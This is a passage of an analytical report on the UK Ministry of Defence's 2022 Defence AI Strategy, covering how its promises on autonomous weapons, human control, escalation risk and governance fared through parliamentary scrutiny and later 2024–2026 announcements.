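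The objection about controls has some force. A weapon that could attack by itself might never do so under British rules, but a ban based only on what it could do would still cover it. The fear of a ban is a less convincing reason to have no definition. Dr Tom Watts, a specialist on autonomous weapons, urged Britain in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to align its definition with those of partners such as the United States. The United States has a definition, and this has not committed it to a treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the country was expected to oppose even starting negotiations on one at a United Nations conference in November 2026. Britain might find diplomatic pressure harder to resist, but it could define a weapon and still argue against banning it.

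Lord Browne told the House that making policy without a definition of autonomous weapons was like making a suit for a man whose measurements were secret. Taddeo had warned the committee that vagueness lets unscrupulous states build such weapons without calling them autonomous. The international lawyer Noam Lubell instead preferred rules that would apply to any system, however people classified it, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He pointed out that some problems arise earlier, when software identifies possible targets for a person to attack. A definition of autonomous weapons would not cover those problems.

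Lubell's argument supports the MOD's reluctance to rely on a definition, but it also increases the need for clear rules on human involvement. The MOD had declined to give a definition and had not yet given detailed rules. It rejected the committee's call for a swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which Minto said would be "a gift to our adversaries", and preferred to build agreement on good practice under existing law.

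Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, gave the government's reply "two cheers". He welcomed its commitment to human control throughout a system's life, but not its refusal to define the weapons. Lord Mitchell, another member, called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces who advised three companies with an interest in military AI, was more worried that too much caution would hold Britain back.

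### Escalation and existential risk

The strategy also covers dangers that no single weapon would create. The Ministry of Defence warned that autonomous systems might behave unexpectedly and that reduced human involvement could "create spirals of violence and escalation". For example, one navy's automatic defences might shoot down a drone that had drifted off course. The other side's system might treat this as an attack and fire back, and the two could exchange several shots before either government knew what had happened.

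This risk comes from the same speed that made automatic defence attractive in the hypersonic example. A ship may have to respond without waiting for a person if it is to survive, but two ships doing this could start a war by accident. The MOD offered to work on codes of conduct and other "confidence-building measures", and to talk to potential adversaries as well as allies. It also said it would learn from industries such as finance, which has procedures to limit sudden shocks. These proposals were sensible, but they were statements of intent with no deadlines, and most needed other countries to cooperate.

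The MOD was firmer about its own conduct. It wrote in the strategy that there must be "no 'race to the bottom'", meaning no pursuit of military capability without regard for safeguards. But it also wrote there that it must develop and deploy algorithms "faster than our adversaries" and be "prepared to tolerate increased risk". The MOD can do both only if it can speed up without testing less. It argued in the policy paper that safety and responsibility do not impede innovation, which is often true because engineers and allies are more willing to work with a careful organisation. But Whittlestone and colleagues were right to say that some systems would require "strategic patience", since thorough testing takes time.

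The MOD promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks". Existential risks are those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Whittlestone and colleagues listed this promise among the commitments that reflected their recommendations, so their comments on the drafts may well have contributed to it. The MOD promised only to consider such risks, and didn't say what they might be or who would study them. In the same chapter it wrote that AI "is not itself a threat", which suggests it didn't expect the danger to come from AI systems that people could no longer control.

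To give the promise some substance, Whittlestone and colleagues proposed an advisory panel of specialists in extreme risks. They argued that spotting such risks takes different expertise from dealing with immediate ones. They had an interest in the idea, since they offered to help with the panel, but the argument is sound because someone good at testing image-recognition software may know little about how wars escalate. The government's closest answer, in its 2024 reply, was a promise that the MOD would work with the new AI Safety Institute on threats from the most advanced AI.

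### Human control of nuclear weapons

The MOD promised that, whatever use Britain made of AI in its strategic systems, it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". It encouraged other nuclear states to promise the same.

The promise prevents Britain from letting a machine decide to launch, but it doesn't keep AI out of the systems that detect an attack, analyse the warning or carry messages. The Lords committee wanted Britain to lead efforts to ban AI from all of these. It feared that an enemy might hack the software or corrupt its training data, and that leaders might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact. AI could also leave them less time to think. The government replied by repeating its 2022 promise, which didn't address the committee's concern, because a prime minister acting on a false warning would still be exercising human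 political control.

Lisvane acknowledged part of the case against a complete ban when he said that machine learning could improve early warning. In the Lords debate, Lord Stevens recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's report of an American missile attack was false. The Earl of Erroll thought that AI might have recognised such a false alarm sooner than a person would, but admitted that it "might have done the opposite".

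## What happened to the commitments and to the people who made them?

Outsiders cannot easily test the MOD's promises about weapons it has not yet fielded. Other promises from 2022 are easier to check, because they had deadlines or should have left some public trace. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A formal response from every part of defence within six months | Cannot be confirmed |
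| A review of AI every year | Cannot be confirmed |
| A rewrite of the strategy after two years | Missed, then promised again for late 2026 |
| A working Defence AI Centre | Partly met: it operates, but with limited influence |
| Officers accountable for AI ethics | Met, but only after November 2024 |
| Openness about how the MOD uses AI | Partly met |

### The deadlines

The formal responses were due by December 2022. Two years later, the Defence Committee, whose MPs scrutinise the MOD, reported in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) that it was "not clear which parts of Defence have responded". The army had published its own AI strategy in October 2023, and the navy had written an "adoption roadmap" but kept it private. Copinger-Symes told MPs in March 2024 that Strategic Command would "probably" publish its approach for areas such as intelligence and medicine (Defence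 Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024).

Every command may have responded. The strategy did not require anyone to publish the responses, and it let commands cover AI in other plans. But if MPs running an inquiry couldn't find out which commands had responded, nobody outside the department could hold a command to its response.

There is even less evidence that the innovation board held its annual review. Lincoln told the MPs about "a series of boards" and an AI delivery group that he chaired, which shows that officials were meeting about AI but not that the review took place.

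The rewrite was due in June 2024, during a general election campaign. The campaign excuses a short delay, but not one of 18 months. In December 2025 Moore-Bick, by then head of the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, was still presenting "emerging thinking" on the need for a refresh, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025).

The 2022 text had aged badly. It appeared five months before ChatGPT, and the AI company Faculty told the inquiry that large language models had made some of its main assumptions obsolete. Palantir, another supplier, said that Ukraine had already proved a use of AI in planning that the MOD had classed as "AI future". Both companies would gain if the MOD bought AI faster, but their examples are specific enough to be useful. One argument against rewriting the strategy at all is that AI moves so fast that any new version would be out of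 date too, as Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the MPs.

The MOD also missed a smaller target, to offer cloud computing for secret data by the end of 2022. Lincoln said that such a service had been running on the department's own premises since early 2023. The MOD was still looking for a commercial supplier, which it needed for the more sophisticated tools.

### The hearing of March 2024

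On 19 March 2024 the Defence Sub-Committee held the last hearing of its inquiry into AI. Sir Jeremy Quin, who had launched the strategy as a minister, was now one of the MPs asking questions. Cartlidge, who held Quin's old job, answered them alongside Lincoln and Copinger-Symes, who had become deputy commander of Strategic Command. Copinger-Symes was the only witness who had argued for the strategy at its launch. Wallace and Lee, who had also argued for it then, had left their posts in 2023.

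Emma Lewell-Buck, the chair, said witnesses had described a "say-do gap" between the MOD's rhetoric and reality, and asked how the department measured its progress. Cartlidge said the most important measure was better military results, but accepted that some were hard to quantify. His clearest example was AI that helped the navy maintain its Wildcat helicopters, so that more could fly. Lincoln claimed "substantial progress" on the strategy's four objectives and agreed to send the details in writing.

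John Spellar, a Labour MP, pointed out that AI was a small part of Lincoln's job and asked who was driving the work. Lincoln described a "hub and spoke" arrangement without naming who was driving it. The centre set policy and standards while each command met its own needs, the same division of duties as in 2022.

Richard Drax asked whether the MOD was "AI-ready", which was the strategy's first objective. Cartlidge said it was not yet at the highest level everywhere and that he "would like to go a lot further". Lincoln said that about 40 senior leaders had joined a digital training programme, which had held six sessions so far, one of them on AI. One session is little training for the "foundational and strategic understanding" of AI that the strategy had called for senior leaders to have.

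Copinger-Symes was the most candid. When Sarah Atherton asked whether defence had the resources and skills to keep up, he replied that "the easy answer is no", and added that the whole country, and probably the West, lacked them too. At the launch he had said the forces must become AI-ready very quickly. He now admitted they were not moving as fast as he would like.

Atherton also asked for a definition of "meaningful human control". Cartlidge offered "context-appropriate human involvement" instead and used the Phalanx gun to explain it. Copinger-Symes said more plainly that in decisions about killing people "you want to have human involvement quite close to that decision". That is stricter than the policy paper, which allows humans to set limits well in advance. He called it a "principled view", but he was answering a question at a hearing, and the written policy did not change. Lincoln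 said that the MOD was not using AI in nuclear weapons systems. This goes beyond the 2022 promise of human political control, but it describes only current practice.

Quin asked how the MOD would consider AI early enough when it bought equipment and how small companies could take part, but he asked nothing about the strategy itself. He said businesses had told him that the Pentagon was easier to deal with. He praised Cartlidge's procurement reforms, then warned, when discussing safety lessons from the Ajax armoured vehicle, that a department could have recommendations "on paper" without following them "in practice". The inquiry reached a similar conclusion about AI.

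His questions on the panel about procurement were sharp because he knew how ministers approve projects under pressure. But his position was awkward, because he was also helping to examine a policy he had presented to Parliament.

### The committee's verdict

The July 2024 election stopped the inquiry before the MPs could report. A new Defence Committee used their evidence and published its findings on 10 January 2025. It thought the strategy's ambitions were appropriate, but found that the MOD had not set out clear plans for achieving them or measuring progress. The MOD had an implementation plan but had not published it. The committee concluded that the department still treated AI as "a novelty or a niche interest".

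The committee left the ethics of AI weapons to the Lords, who had found the safeguards too vague, and instead criticised the MOD for adopting AI too slowly. Both criticisms can be right, since a department can be slow both to adopt AI and to write the rules for it.

The Defence Committee welcomed the Defence AI Centre but doubted its power. The one-star officer who ran it ranked well below the heads of the commands, and witnesses were unsure where the centre was based or whether it had premises. techUK couldn't tell whether the centre could impose an approach on the army, navy and air force.

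The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre published a playbook of possible military uses of AI in February 2024, and Lincoln later said that it was in contact with about 500 companies. The centre's listed activities include hackathons with robot dogs and AI trials with Australia and the United States. It also describes what it will do as it "continues to mature".

The committee wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, who heads the armed forces, to lead their transformation, including the adoption of AI. It also asked the new Labour government whether it still supported the strategy. Lewell-Buck presented the report to the Commons three days after publication, as recorded in Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025). When Sir Julian Lewis asked her whether the MOD had specialists able to judge new proposals, she replied that the MPs "still do not have a clear picture"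 of the ministry's work on AI.

The government responded on 4 April 2025 (Defence Committee, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). Lincoln, who had defended the strategy as the responsible official, had left a week earlier. The new ministers did not abandon the approach, and that October the MOD wrote that its "2022 case for developing and using AI" had "only strengthened".

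### JSP 936 and the ethics officers

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) issued JSP 936, its detailed rules on dependable AI, on 13 November 2024, 29 months after the policy paper. Each of the department's component organisations then nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the officers' first year, lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the army to the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads, but does not name the officers.

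The project team for the army's drone-footage software would gather evidence that the software works and that people understand its risks. The army's senior officer makes sure there is a process for checking that evidence and a way to raise concerns, and submits a yearly statement on whether the army is following the rules. Staff manage most risks at the lowest suitable level, but novel, risky or contentious projects may need approval from very senior people, including ministers.

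The officer is responsible for the army's system of checks, while others are responsible for testing the software, certifying it and deciding when to use it. That makes sense in an organisation as large as the army, where one person could not inspect every project. It also means that an officer could run a sound process and still know little about a particular system that failed.

The MOD said the work was at a "formative stage". More than half the organisations had introduced training or guidance on AI ethics, but all of them reported a shortage of qualified people, which the MOD called the most significant challenge. The shortage weakens any rules that require expert judgement.

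The Ministry of Defence also concluded that the level of governance "matches the level of AI activity". That is hard to check, because the ministry summarised the organisations' own statements without publishing them, and did not say how many AI systems they had or how many had gone wrong. The published version urges the department to act on "the report's recommendations" but does not list them. The officers are still a real improvement on 2022, when the policy paper promised accountability but few people outside head office had a defined role in delivering it.

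### Who chairs the ethics panel?

The Ethics Advisory Panel lost its chair when Lincoln left. *MoD second perm sec departs as department 'streamlines' leadership* (Markson, 2025) reported that his last day was 28 March 2025. The ministry's new leadership structure took effect on 1 April. John Healey, the Defence Secretary, said that four directors general, for strategy and transformation, people, policy, and finance, would report to the Permanent Secretary. He did not mention a Second Permanent Secretary, so the post seems to have ended when Lincoln left.

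The panel's web page was not updated to match, and in August 2026 it still listed the Second Permanent Secretary as chair. The minutes are more reliable. Professor Tim Dafforn, the Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired the meeting on 3 December 2025, standing in for the Director General for Transformation. Moore-Bick told members that the department had yet to confirm their future chair. The Director General was therefore the acting chair at the end of 2025, but a permanent appointment cannot be confirmed.

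This was the panel's eleventh meeting in almost five years, and its first since February. According to the web page, it meets "several times a year". Members asked to meet more often so they could help shape policy, and officials agreed to draw up a schedule. Drone Wars UK had also complained in 2023 about how rarely the panel met.

Members of the panel wanted the refreshed policy to cover AI agents, cyber security and the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, and they wanted more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said software that helps people choose targets can mistake a civilian for a fighter, but that harm follows only if a person believes the error and acts on it. Users must therefore be able to challenge the software's output, he said. Some members feared a gradual change in which people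 remained formally in charge while the machines' requirements increasingly shaped their decisions. The 2022 rule does little about this because it covers weapons that select their own targets, and here a person still makes the final choice.

### The message to staff in 2026

On 10 June 2026 Healey and four other leaders sent every member of defence a letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). The others were Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff; Jeremy Pocklington, the Permanent Secretary; Rupert Pearce, the National Armaments Director; and Maddy McTernan, the Chief of Defence Nuclear. They wrote that Britain must "adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries", wording very close to that of 2022.

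The practical demands in the letter were new. The leaders told staff to use AI in their daily work, and promised AI objectives for civil servants and AI in every major exercise. They also wanted the most advanced commercial models available at every security classification. The 2022 strategy was mostly about preparing the organisation, while the leaders now assumed that useful tools already existed and that people were adopting them too slowly.

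Two of the letter's 22 actions deal mainly with ethics or testing. One is to develop the department's legal and ethical framework, and the other is to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to evaluate any model quickly. Another action is to assess how AI changes the risks and opportunities of deterrence. Only the action on training has a deadline, "within the next year". The leaders promised to say later what they would do and by when. The Defence Committee had asked for those details 17 months earlier.

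They also called for a move "away from scepticism" about AI. That is reasonable if it means trying tools before dismissing them. But six months earlier the ethics panel had asked for better ways for people to disagree with a machine, and people who have learned not to be sceptical may be less willing to disagree.

Speaking the same day, Knighton (2026) admitted in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* that the forces' uses of AI were still small and partly experimental. He announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (RAID), which would report directly to him. Its four jobs were to combine intelligence from many sources, map the radio and radar signals around a force, automate operational planning, and run swarms of AI-enabled drones. The taskforce could hire outside the normal rules and sign contracts without several layers of approval.

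This partly meets the committee's proposal that the Chief of the Defence Staff should lead. It also suggests that the Defence AI Centre could not get tools to the front line fast enough by itself, although Knighton praised its experts and said the taskforce would work with them.

Knighton was more open about AI's dangers than Wallace had been. He said he was "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters" and half hoped that progress would slow. But he put that debate aside because he thought existing tools could already transform war and that an enemy that adopted them faster would win. He concluded that the forces should run greater risks where the opportunity was greater. The strategy had also accepted "increased risk", but Knighton applied the idea to a taskforce subject to fewer approvals and to a drone-swarm project.

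Knighton said the MOD would "not compromise" on responsible use, and that a human would be accountable for any decision about lethal force. He promised context-appropriate human involvement in the "development" of all AI systems. Taken literally, that is weaker than the 2022 policy, which also covers a weapon's use, but he was probably speaking loosely, since he also said the policy "remains". Accountability doesn't guarantee control, because an officer can be accountable for a swarm's attack without having had any chance to stop it.

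He also announced a new group of outside experts to advise on AI, with support from Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser. Its members would cover ethics as well as technology, but he did not explain how it would work with the existing ethics panel.

Both the letter and the speech promised a new strategic approach to AI, which Knighton said would appear "later in the year". Healey left before publishing it. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary* that Britain had a new prime minister and a new Defence Secretary by 21 July. The new minister's plans for the strategy are unclear, and publication of its replacement could not be confirmed by early December.

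### Openness about AI

The MOD has published more than it had to, including the panel's minutes, the playbook and the 2025 report on ethics officers. The department described the report as part of its "transparency commitment", and officials ended it with a note that humans had written it, using AI only to check spelling and summarise.

That note did not reflect a department-wide system. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), published that November, reported a freedom of information finding that the department has no central tracking of this use and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. It is sensible for the person who used the tool to check a routine briefing, but if a model turned out to have a consistent flaw, the department would struggle to find the affected documents. Members of the ethics panel had raised a similar problem about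 operations the year before, and suggested that the forces should record where AI had informed the many small decisions behind a larger one.

The campaign group Action on Armed Violence criticised the MOD more broadly in October 2026. Overton (2026) argued in *Britain's military AI revolution* that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raised doubts about human control. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because an enemy could exploit a list of military AI's weaknesses. But that does not justify withholding the dates of annual reviews or the names of the commands that answered in 2022, from which an enemy could learn almost nothing.
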